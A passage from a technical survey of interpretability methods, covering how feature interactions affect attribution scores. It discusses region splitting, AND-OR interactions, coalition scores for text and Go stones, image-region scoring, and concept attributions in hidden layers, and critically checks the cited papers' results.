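Another approach keeps the features or concepts as they are and reduces their interactions by dividing the inputs into regions. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1. Over all the data, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. In the region where x₂ = 1, the term is 3x₁, and in the region where x₂ = −1, it is −3x₁.

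GRANITE chooses the regions with a small decision tree. For single features, it minimises the difference between a feature's effect alone and its effect when removed from the full input. It can do the same for groups of features, so only interactions between groups count. On hourly bike rental data, it separates working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. For a boosted-tree model, one level of splits left 30% of the original difference, two levels left 12% and three levels left 4%.

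Three levels can produce eight regions, each with its own explanation. Herbinger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and agreement, and note that smoothly changing effects may require many regions. Larger feature groups require fewer regions, but the researchers leave how to choose those groups to future work.

An analyst who can still choose the model can limit its interactions. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks that are sums of smaller networks, each of which uses only a few features. They merge smaller networks that share a feature, so that the resulting groups have no features in common, and cap the size of the largest group. The model is then additive across groups, so with a fixed baseline all four readings of a group's credit agree. The researchers use the groups for a different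 purpose, to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction.

The cap did little harm to accuracy in their tests. On bike-sharing data, a model that included every possible pair of features, and so put all the features in one group, had an accuracy of 0.923, while a model with groups of at most four features had 0.916. On seven of the other eight datasets, the capped model was at least as accurate as the one with all pairs. Allowing interactions of up to four features and groups of up to six raised the bike model's accuracy to 0.930, but the larger groups made its explanations much harder to compute.

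## Phrases in film reviews and stone shapes in Go

iShap and Shapley Sets start from features that already exist as columns. With text, the analyst has to choose the features first. A language model reads word pieces, people read words, and meaning often belongs to whole phrases. Zheng and colleagues ask which of these units match the way a model uses its input. They propose a score for any set of features and a ratio that measures how far the set acts as a unit. They test these on film reviews and on positions from the board game Go, among other data.

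### Word pieces, words or phrases

One of their examples is the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside." Suppose the model's software splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing", and the idiom adds 1 to the output only if all its parts are present. With word pieces as features, the idiom has five parts, so Shapley values give each part 1/5. The two pieces of "raining" add up to 2/5, while "cats" gets 1/5. With words as features, "raining" and "cats" get 1/4 each. The whole phrase gets 1 in both cases, and "raining" looks twice as important as "cats" in the first case only because the software split it in two.

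Adding up the scores of a word's pieces is nevertheless a common way to score the word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this with SHAP values, on the grounds that it preserves their additivity. The total over the whole text stays the same, but a word's score can still depend on where the software splits the word.

The choice between words and word pieces may matter less for finding the important parts of a text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) computed attributions for a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The test deleted the highest-scoring parts of each text and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Results for words and word pieces differed by at most 0.03. How words were removed mattered more. In one task, the average fall was 0.664 when words were deleted and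 0.598 when a mask marker replaced them. These tests compare rankings, so they don't show that a word's summed score has the right size.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users divide the text into longer units themselves, because single words miss meaning that spans several words. People in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods. This supports letting readers choose the units, but a phrase that makes sense to a reader may not be a unit for the model.

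### AND and OR interactions

The idiom is an AND interaction, the kind of effect that the interaction term m(T) measures. Masking any one of its words removes it.

Two words can also be redundant. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only if we mask both. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, call this an OR interaction. If the effect is −1, a single OR term of −1 describes it. Without OR terms, we would need three interaction terms: −1 for each word and +1 for the pair, to correct for counting the effect twice.

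Li and Zhang therefore describe the output with both kinds of term:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(T) + Σ I_or(T)

The first sum covers every set T that lies entirely within S. The second covers every T that has at least one feature in S.

Some phrases need both an AND term and an OR term. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". This can happen if, for example, the output is 0 without either word, −1 with only one of them and +1 with both. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/2, although each is negative on its own. An OR term of −1 and an AND term of +2 describe the same outputs. The two words' scores sum to 1, the right total for "never fails".

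It is difficult to decide how much of the output to describe with each kind of term. AND terms alone can reproduce the output for every masked version of the input, and so can OR terms alone, so masking can't show which mixture is correct. Li and Zhang divide v into an AND part and an OR part to minimise the sum of the terms' absolute values, which favours short explanations. They also suggest allowing errors of up to 5% of v(N) − v(∅) to shorten the explanation further. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses the same criterion.

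Shapley values do not depend on this choice. They divide each AND or OR term equally among its features, and every valid mixture gives the same totals.

### The coalition score

Zheng and colleagues use these terms to define a score for a set of features S, which they call a coalition. It gives S the share |S|/|T| of every interaction T that contains all of S:

coalition score of S = Σ |S|/|T| × (I_and(T) + I_or(T))

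In the five-part idiom, "rain" and "-ing" together get 2/5. Interactions that contain only some of the features in S do not count.

The researchers prove that the gap between the summed score and the coalition score comes entirely from those partial interactions, so the two scores are equal when there are none. An interaction T that contains some but not all of S contributes |T ∩ S|/|T| times its effect to the gap. This is because Shapley values split each interaction's effect equally among its features, so the summed score includes a share of every interaction that touches S.

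The simplest test of the definition is f = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. The summed score and the group Shapley value of {1, 2} are both 2. If we describe the model with one term for each feature, the coalition score is 0 because no interaction contains both features, even though they produce the whole output.

The table compares the scores of {1, 2} in several models, using AND terms and treating feature 3 as the other group.

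| Model | Summed score (Shapley) | Group Shapley value | Coalition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Like the Shapley interaction index, the coalition score measures the effect that features have as a unit, not how much they contribute. It can be 0 for an entire input. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} each have a coalition score of 1, but all four features together score 0.

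One irrelevant word has the same effect. Zheng and colleagues consider it desirable for a set to score 0 if any of its members never affects the output. So if a model ignores "the", the phrase "the mesmerizing performances" must score 0, however strongly the other two words affect the output.

To make the scores add up to the output, the researchers add a leftover term for the effects of the partial interactions. The output minus the baseline output then equals the coalition score of S, plus the Shapley values of all features outside S, plus the leftover term. In x₁ + x₂, the leftover term is the whole output of 2. The researchers checked this equation on neural networks and found errors below one in a million for sets of various sizes. But the equation is always true, because the leftover term is defined as the difference between the summed score and the coalition score, so the small errors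 show that the code works but don't show that the score is useful.

The theorem also does not explain the conflict that the paper starts from, which Zheng and colleagues define as the difference between a group's score when it is a single player and the sum of its members' scores. In x₁x₂x₃, there are no partial interactions, so the coalition score equals the summed score of 2/3, but the group Shapley value is 1/2. In x₁x₃, the summed score equals the group Shapley value but not the coalition score.

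### How the AND–OR split changes the score

Unlike the summed score, the coalition score depends on how we divide the output between AND and OR terms. The next table shows two valid ways to describe each of three outputs.

| Output | Terms | Total absolute size | Coalition score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boring" and "disappointing" | −1 and −1 for the words, AND +1 | 3 | +1 |
| | OR −1 | 1 | −1 |
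| "Never" and "fails" | −1 and −1 for the words, AND +3 | 5 | +3 |
| | OR −1, AND +2 | 3 | +1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | +1 and +1 for the features | 2 | 0 |
| | AND +1, OR +1 | 2 | 2 |

For the two phrases, Li and Zhang's criterion selects the description most people would find sensible. If the description used only AND terms, "boring and disappointing" would have a positive score even though the model treats it as negative.

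For x₁ + x₂, the criterion does not single out one description. An AND term and an OR term, each of size 1, together give an output of 1 if one feature is present and 2 if both are, as do two separate features. Both descriptions have two terms and a total size of 2. Mixtures of the two are equally good, so the coalition score can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on where the numerical search stops. This derivation covers only a tiny model, but a clear answer from an interaction measure matters most for simple addition.

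### Testing whether a phrase is a unit

The coalition score can be small for several reasons, so Zheng and colleagues also define a ratio, Q(S). Its numerator sums the absolute sizes of the interactions that contain all of S, each weighted by S's share of it. Its denominator is the same weighted sum over all interactions that include any feature in S. Q is 1 if the features in S only ever act together and 0 if they never do. In x₁ + x₁x₂, Q({1, 2}) is 1/2.

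The ratio R′ makes the same comparison for a single feature in the set. R also applies to a single feature, but it compares net effects instead of absolute sizes, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

The researchers first tested the ratios on 20 invented functions, each a weighted sum of products of features that were 0 or 1. They trained a small neural network to reproduce each function and computed the ratios for three kinds of group.

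| Group | Mean Q | Mean R′ | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inside an interaction, never split by one | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Inside some interactions and split by others | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.471 |
| Only ever split | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The ratios clearly separate the three kinds. But the functions contained only products, so the test does not show that the method can recover OR interactions.

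For the film reviews, the researchers trained two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They used the log-odds of the correct answer as v and selected ten words by hand from each sentence. In a sentence praising the "mesmerizing performances" of a film's leads, those two words had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. In another sentence, which described a film as "easily rivaling blair witch", the researchers deliberately chose "rivaling blair", which cuts the title Blair Witch in half. Those two words had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large.

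The printed Q values for "mesmerizing performances" do not fit the definitions. Q's formula makes it the harmonic mean of the members' R′ values, so it must lie between them. BERT-large's R′ values are 0.682 and 0.685, which makes Q about 0.68, and LLaMA's values give 0.69. The printed value for "rivaling blair" does fit, and the recomputed values for "mesmerizing performances", the phrase that makes sense, are still well above it.

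Even so, two sentences are little evidence. The paper gives no typical value of Q for random pairs of words, so we can't tell whether 0.425 is low.

Q also cannot show where a phrase begins and ends. If "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" affect the output only as a complete idiom, every interaction that includes "cats" or "and" includes both, so the fragment "cats and" has a Q of 1, the same as the full idiom. An interaction among "rivaling", "blair" and "witch" likewise raises the Q of "rivaling blair". A high Q means that the chosen words act together, but other words may be part of the same phrase. To find the complete phrase, an analyst would have to keep adding words until Q falls.

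### Stone shapes in KataGo

Go has a long tradition of named shapes, arrangements of stones that players learn to recognise, so a program's units can be compared with those of human experts. KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top players, includes a value network that estimates each side's chance of winning. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, applied the coalition score to this network, and Zheng and colleagues later reported more results.

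The researchers explained positions from games KataGo played against itself. In the later paper, professional players selected ten stones to study, five of each colour. Absence is easier to define here than in text, since a missing stone is an empty point. The other stones stayed on the board as a fixed background. This limited the number of positions to evaluate to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but it hides interactions between the selected stones and the background. If a selected stone matters only because of a background stone, the effect is attributed to the selected stone alone.

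The value v was the log-odds of a win for White. Removing stones can leave one side with far more stones than the other, which rarely happens in the network's training games. The network's estimates level off on such boards, and Zhou and colleagues found that this creates complicated interactions among many stones. They subtracted a correction that depends on the difference in stone numbers, after which the share of interactions with small effects rose from 80–85% to more than 90%. The scores therefore explain the adjusted output rather than the network's own estimate.

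Few of the interactions were large, but each position still had about 100 to 250 large ones, which is too many to teach. The researchers looked for smaller sets of stones that appeared in several interactions and scored 50 such shapes, chosen with guidance from professional players.

Some scores seemed to match the players' judgement. In one game, the shape {1, 3, 8} scored higher than {1, 2, 3, 8}, and the players agreed that stone 2 was a wasted move. But adding a stone can lower the coalition score even if the stone is valuable. Suppose White's advantage were x₁x₃x₈ + 5x₂. Stone 2 would be worth more than the other three together, but adding it to {1, 3, 8} would lower the score from 1 to 0, because no interaction contains all four.

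Another comparison avoids this problem because the shapes have the same number of stones. The network scored {1, 5, 8} higher than {1, 2, 8}, and the players considered stone 5 more valuable than stone 2 because it protected other white stones. Comparing the ordinary Shapley values of stones 2 and 5 would be a more direct way to tell which stone is more valuable.

Other scores puzzled the players. In one position, {6, 7, 8} scored 1.00, favouring White, while {3, 6, 7} scored −1.15, favouring Black. In another, {1, 2, 3, 4} scored 1.34 and {1, 2, 3, 9} scored −1.71. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network has learned long-term patterns from far more games than any person can study, whereas people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead. They hired five expert players to examine more positions, and the players said they had learned something new.

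The surprising scores could also come from the method, which lets each output change by up to 0.38 to shorten the list of interactions. The AND–OR split may also not be unique. We cannot tell from the players' opinions which explanation is right, and the professionals who interpreted the shapes in the first study also co-wrote it. A stronger test would check whether studying the shapes improves anyone's play.

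### Longer texts

Ten features are enough for a short sentence or a corner of a Go board, but a film review can have hundreds of words. Adding features increases both the computation and the error. The interaction term for ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, and if those outputs have independent errors of equal size, the error in the term is 32 times the error in a single output.

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, can handle about 1,000 inputs, such as words. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that most involve fewer than five inputs. It describes the output with parity terms, whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of their words are masked. The researchers chose these terms because an earlier method based on AND interactions amplified noise too much to be practical. By their formula, a text of 1,000 words requires roughly 40,000 masked versions.

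In tests on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for long, randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score single features. But random masking usually removes about half the words, so these results are weaker evidence of what happens when a reader deletes one phrase from an otherwise complete review. The group-removal effect measures that directly for a phrase chosen in advance.

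## Regions of an image

A photograph isn't divided into units like words or phrases, so the analyst has to draw the region. A common approach is to score every pixel, outline an object such as a dog, and add up the scores inside the outline. If this sum measures how much the dog mattered, it should predict how the output changes when we black out the dog or show it alone. Image researchers already test pixel scores by removing and adding pixels.

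### Insertion and deletion tests

A deletion test starts from the full image and removes the highest-scoring pixels first, a few at a time. The faster the probability of the predicted class falls, the better the scores. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faster rise in probability means better scores. Both tests summarise the probability curve by the area under it.

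These tests use only the order of the pixels. Multiplying every score by ten would leave both curves unchanged but make every region's sum ten times larger. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, define a stricter measure that checks the sums themselves:

deletion error of S = |v(N) − v(N∖S) − sum of the scores in S|

insertion error of S = |v(S) − v(∅) − sum of the scores in S|

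The deletion error is the gap between the summed score and the effect of removing the group, and the insertion error is the gap between that score and the effect of the group alone.

Testing whole regions can also reverse a ranking of methods. In their 2023 version, You and colleagues compared seven methods on 50 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score when the researchers removed individual pixels (0.24) but the worst when they removed whole regions (0.56). One possible reason is that removing scattered pixels speckles the entire image, which can disrupt a network's prediction whatever those pixels show. The regions came from the researchers' own model, which had the best score in the regional test (0.28), so the choice of regions may have favoured it.

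Because there is no natural order for adding the pixels within a region, the current version of the paper uses a different test, which grows or shrinks all regions together in steps of 10% of the image. You et al. also warn that deletion tests are unfair for comparing different models. Suppose a photograph shows several flowers, and one model uses only the flower in the corner while another averages over all of them. Removing the corner flower ruins the first model's prediction but barely affects the second's, even if both explanations are accurate.

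### Removals that no list of scores can predict

The smallest function that defeats single-feature scores is x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. Removing feature 1, feature 2 or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the features score a and b, correct predictions require a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1, which is impossible. The three deletion errors are |1 − a|, |1 − b| and |1 − a − b|. Since

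(1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) = 1

the errors always add up to at least 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients, which give each feature 1/2, reach this minimum with errors of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

The same problem arises for every function with an interaction. For the scores to predict the effect of removing any single feature, each score must equal the effect of removing its feature. The sums of these scores are then correct for every group of features only if removal effects always add up, which means the function is additive.

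To see how the error grows, You and colleagues computed the lowest possible total deletion error for products of 2 to 20 features. This minimum closely follows an exponential curve, roughly doubling with each added feature. In the 2023 version of their paper, they concluded that exponential error is unavoidable, although their theorem covered only up to 20 features. In the current version, they call the exponential growth a conjecture.

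For products, we can settle the conjecture by hand. Averaging a list of scores over all reorderings of the features cannot increase its total error, so we can give every feature the same score a. With d features, the total is the sum of C(d, k) × |1 − ka| over k = 1 to d, where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k features. The minimum occurs when 1/a is about half of d, and it equals C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This grows exponentially, but so does the number of groups we could remove:

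| Features in the product | Lowest total deletion error | Groups tested | Lowest average error | Average error of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 251 | 1,023 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 184,755 | 1,048,575 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The lowest possible average error falls as features are added, so the exponential growth comes from the number of groups, not from worse predictions for each group. The scores that achieve this minimum are not complete, since for 20 features they add up to about twice the output. Complete scores that treat all features equally are wrong by about half the output on average.

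Insertion errors are much easier to avoid. For a product, giving every feature a score of 0 is correct for every group except the full set. You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping products, the smallest being x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The sums for {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} should be 0, 0 and 2, but the first two sums must add up to the third, so the total error is at least 2. Feature scores of 0, 1 and 0 reach this minimum.

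The curve fitted by You et al. again grows exponentially for larger versions. But with 18 features in three equal blocks, giving every feature a score of 0 produces a total error of only 128 over 262,143 groups, because the output stays at 0 for nearly every group. The insertion result is therefore weak evidence against pixel scores. Interaction between features causes both results. You et al. attribute them to "highly correlated features", but the proofs involve no data distribution.

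### Why scores for groups escape

For x₁x₂, we can give a score of 1 to the group {1, 2} and none to the single features. If the group loses its score as soon as we remove any member, this predicts every removal and every insertion. You and colleagues prove that the same works for any polynomial, with at most one group for each distinct set of features that it multiplies together. The groups may overlap, as {1, 2} and {2, 3} do in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. (The formulas in the 2023 version counted the wrong groups, and the current version corrects them.)

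With a zero baseline, these group scores are the interaction terms m(T), which always reproduce v exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation. In the model where any one of 20 features is enough, all 1,048,575 non-empty groups have non-zero terms.

### A model built as a sum over regions

You and colleagues avoid this long list by changing the model. Their Sum-of-Parts model wraps an existing network, in this case a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of square patches. It makes a prediction in three steps:

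1. A group generator looks at the whole image and selects 20 overlapping groups, each with 20% of the patches.
2. The original network makes a separate prediction from each group, with the rest of the image blacked out.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many are zero.

By construction, the output is the sum of the groups' contributions, where each group's contribution is its weight times its prediction.

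The model is less accurate than the original network, with an error rate of 26.7% compared with 9.7% on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Its error rate was still lower than those of the 14 alternatives, most of which also predict from a small part of the image. The model also runs the network 20 times per image, although its accuracy hardly improved beyond five groups.

The contributions describe how the model computed this output, but they don't predict what happens if we remove a region and run the model again. Suppose two groups each predict 10 and have a weight of 1/2, so each contributes 5. If we black out one, the selector can move all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 10. You et al. observe this kind of compensation in their deletion tests.

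The group generator might itself recognise the object and encode its label in the groups' shapes. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the label from the groups' outlines alone. A simple linear model reached 2.62% accuracy, compared with 0.10% for chance, so the outlines carry a little information about the label. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the groups do not leak the label, because a convolutional network did no better than chance.

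The learned groups also do not always match objects. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups when the model was right and 57.3% when it was wrong. If a group contains half a dog and some grass, the analyst still has to decide how much of the group's contribution to attribute to the dog.

### Archipelago

An earlier method, Archipelago, looks for regions that interact, without changing the model. Tsang and colleagues first use an algorithm called Quickshift to divide the image into superpixels, which are small patches of nearby pixels with similar colours. These superpixels are the players from the start, and absent ones are replaced with black.

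For each pair of superpixels, Archipelago computes the interaction Δ twice, once with all other superpixels present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares of the two results. Squaring lets it detect the interactions in the three-feature majority vote, which cancel out in iShap's average. Archipelago then takes the strongest pairs, merges those that share a superpixel into larger regions, and gives each region its group-alone effect.

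The researchers tested the scores on photographs in which people had labelled the objects. They checked whether segments of the predicted object scored higher than other segments, using only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. On this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the group-alone effect reached 0.919, integrated gradients 0.786 and the group-removal effect 0.705.

Redundancy may explain why removal did worst, for example if a dog's head and body are each enough for the network to recognise the dog. But the test measures agreement with human labels, so an accurate explanation would score poorly if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

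### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (April 2026) looks for interactions between individual pixels instead of superpixels. It begins with masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose tool for outlining objects, and uses the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score in a mask as a seed. It then computes the second derivative of the class score with respect to the seed and each of the other pixels, which measures how much changing one pixel alters the model's sensitivity to the other.

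Pixels whose derivative exceeds a threshold join the seed's set and become seeds themselves, until the set has 2,000 pixels. The method builds five such sets per image. Like Integrated Hessians, it needs a smooth replacement for ReLU.

The threshold admits only positive derivatives, so the search ignores the negative interaction between two pixels when either one is enough to raise the output. The researchers say SAM also encourages sets to stay within one object, but the algorithm in their paper uses SAM's masks only to choose the seeds.

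To score a set, the method draws random subsets T and moves the whole image from the baseline to the input in a straight line. For each subset, it computes

∫₀¹ |Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ| dα / ‖x_T − x′_T‖

where the sum runs over the pixels in T and the denominator is the overall size of their change. It then adds up the results for all the subsets. Without the absolute value and the denominator, each result would be exactly the summed integrated gradients of T. The method therefore uses interactions to choose the regions but scores them with a modified sum of pixel scores.

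The researchers describe the set score as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, m(T), but their formula leaves out the dividend's alternating signs. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature alone gives 1 and the pair gives √2. If each subset counts once, {1, 2} scores 3.41, although the output is 2 and the interaction is zero. This contradicts their claim that the set scores never add up to more than the change in output. The absolute value also hides whether a region raises or lowers the prediction.

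The scores are thus better for ranking regions than for measuring their effects, and the experiments test them as rankings. ROAD, the main test, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy values estimated from their neighbours and measures how much accuracy falls. Higher numbers in the table are better, and each cell gives the result for ImageNet first, then the result for a collection of bird photographs.

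| Network | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.13 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.63 |
| DenseNet | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.65 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.60 |

H-Sets beat integrated gradients in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 on the birds, where single-pixel scores also clearly beat Archipelago.

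It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the second derivatives. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely changed the results. The researchers consider this a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the choice of pixels added to the seed matters little. Choosing seeds at random instead of by integrated gradients lowered the score by up to 0.15. A comparison with pixels chosen only for being near the same seeds would help separate these explanations.

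H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, while integrated gradients took less than a third of a second. The researchers have not yet adapted H-Sets to vision transformers.

### How the segments change the answer

The simplest way to avoid pixel sums is to make superpixels the players and compute their Shapley values. This also takes far less computation, because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but perhaps only 50 superpixels. However, an object usually covers several superpixels, so the analyst still has to add up their scores.

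Suppose a network recognises a dog on grass only if the dog and grass segments are both fully visible. Its output is then a product with one factor per segment, and each segment gets an equal share of the attribution.

| Segments in the dog | Segments in the grass | Summed score of the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 |

The network and the photograph are the same in every row, and removing the dog always lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a segmentation algorithm cuts a spotted dog into more pieces than a plain one, so the spotted dog gets more credit. If the whole dog is one player and the whole grass is another, the dog's score is always 0.50.

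The sum of integrated gradients over a region of an image does not depend on how the rest of the image is segmented. However, if the model's output is a product of pixel values, the share attributed to an object, such as a dog, grows with the number of pixels it covers.

The effect of the segmentation tool on H-Sets varied by network and dataset. Replacing SAM with Quickshift changed the ROAD score by at most 0.01 for three of the four networks on ImageNet, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.58 for DenseNet on the bird images. For MobileNet on the bird images, SAM did slightly worse than either Quickshift or no segmentation.

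### How the fill changes the answer

Whichever regions we choose, we also need something to replace an absent region. Suppose a network recognises a black cat on snow. Let c be the brightness of the cat and s the brightness of the snow, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the output be f = (1 − c) × s. The photograph has c = 0 and s = 1, so the output is 1.

| Fill for absent regions | Drop when we remove the cat | Drop when we remove the snow | Scores of cat and snow |
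|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores. A blank image has an output of 0 whether the fill is black or white, so requiring a baseline output near zero does not rule out either fill.

The fill can also change how methods rank in a test. You et al. repeated their ImageNet deletion test with a random colour from the image instead of black. Sum-of-Parts stayed first of 15 methods, but BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small fixed patches, rose from thirteenth to second.

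Blacking out regions can also produce images unlike any the network has seen. You et al. cite evidence that vision transformers handle such images better than older convolutional networks do. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that under a fixed or marginal fill, models that agree on every realistic image can get different attribution scores, as the two market-stall models did. A conditional fill, which draws plausible content given the visible pixels, avoids this if its estimates are exact.

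Lin and colleagues prove that predictions made with the conditional fill can be more sensitive to small changes in the visible pixels, because those changes can also alter the likely content of the hidden ones. The conditional fill also may not show how much the network relied on a region. If we hide a dog's head but leave its body visible, a good generative model will probably draw another dog's head, so the network's output will hardly change even if it relied heavily on the original head.

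## Concepts inside a network's hidden layers

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, layer by layer, between its input and its output. An internal concept may be a set of neurons (units that each compute one number) or a direction (a fixed pattern of values across a layer). Analysts usually remove a concept by setting its internal values to zero, so they don't need a fill colour as they do when removing a region of an image.

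### Adding up a concept's coordinates

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, built a model that classifies brain tumours from microscope slides. It uses ten concepts, such as the density of cells, the amount of dead tissue and the presence of certain proteins. Four parallel parts of the model, called experts, each represent every concept by a vector of 16 numbers. To score a concept for a tumour class, the researchers multiply each number by the slope of the class's output with respect to it, add up the 16 products and drop the sign:

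score = |Σ cᵢ × ∂y/∂cᵢ|

Without the absolute value, this is a standard method called gradient-times-input. The sum is more meaningful than the 16 individual products because, as with integrated gradients, an invertible linear recoding of the vector leaves the sum unchanged but can change the products completely.

Once the sign is dropped, the scores can't be added to get a combined effect, since two concepts that push the output by +2 and −2 both score 2. Dropping it also hides the direction of the evidence. The protein INI1 scores 1.94 for high-grade tumours in one expert and 2.46 for non-glial tumours in another. The researchers interpret the first score as evidence from the protein's presence and the second as evidence from its loss, but the scores alone don't show this.

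Zero is also a questionable baseline in this model. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "high" and one for "low" and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. An absent concept therefore has its "low" vector, not a vector of zeros. Suppose a concept has a single value, 5 when present and 3 when absent, and the slope is 1. The concept scores 5 when present, although making it absent would lower the output by only 2, and it still scores 3 when absent. In one high-grade case, the mutation H3K27M was among the six highest-scoring concepts even though the model gave it a probability of 0.000. Its absence may be real evidence, or its "low" vector may just be large.

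Each vector also carries information from the slide that the concept's name does not cover, so some of the concept's credit may belong to that information. Wang and colleagues note that their score is a local linear approximation and does not measure the effect of removing a concept.

### When the rest of the network is affine

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out when such scores add up to the output. In their framework, an encoder turns a hidden layer into concept values, and a decoder turns these values back into an approximation of the layer. The rest of the network then computes the output as usual. Let γ be the function that leads from the concept values to the output. The researchers compare three scores:

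- Insertion is the output with only one concept present, minus the output with all concepts at zero. This is the concept's group-alone effect.
- Occlusion is the drop in output when the concept's values become zero, which is its group-removal effect.
- Gradient-times-input is the sum of products described above, with its sign.

If γ is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the three scores are equal and complete. Adding or removing a concept then changes the output by the concept's values times their weights, whatever the other concepts are, and the slopes are those weights.

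A product term breaks this agreement. Let γ = 1 + 2c₁ + 3c₂ + 4c₁c₂, with both concepts at 1. The output is 10, compared with 1 when both concepts are at zero, so complete scores must add up to the difference, 9.

| Score | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | 4 | 5 | 9 |

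Insertion gives no credit for a product of two concepts, because the product is zero when either concept is missing. Occlusion counts the product twice, because removing either concept makes it zero, and it would count a product of ten concepts ten times.

Gradient-times-input matches occlusion here because the output is linear in each concept separately. If the model is c₁² and c₁ is 1, insertion and occlusion both give 1, but gradient-times-input gives 2. Insertion and occlusion agree whenever the output is additive across concepts, and the same is true for groups of inputs.

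For other functions, Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let M be the fastest rate at which the slopes of γ can change, and ‖C‖ the length of the vector of all concept values. For a single input, the sum of the scores differs from the correct change in output by at most M‖C‖². In the example, M is 4 and ‖C‖² is 2, so the limit is 8, and the actual error is 4. The proof compares γ with a straight-line approximation. Half of the limit covers this approximation's error for the whole output, and the other half covers its errors for the separate concepts.

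The researchers tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier whose last layer is affine. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods. For the four methods with affine decoders, the typical error was below 0.00002, which is rounding error. The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder, and its root-mean-square errors just before the last layer were much larger:

| Number of concepts | Insertion | Occlusion | Gradient-times-input |
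|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1.70 | 3.32 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 2.40 | 4.46 | 0.09 |

The theoretical limit was above 1,700 in all three cases, so it is of little practical use for this decoder.

Gradient-times-input probably does well because the decoder is a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. If such a decoder adds no constants inside its ReLU units, gradient-times-input is exactly complete. But complete scores can still be poor predictions of what happens when an input is removed. For example, if the output is the smaller of two numbers, and those numbers are 1 and 3, gradient-times-input gives the 3 a score of 0, yet replacing the 3 with zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

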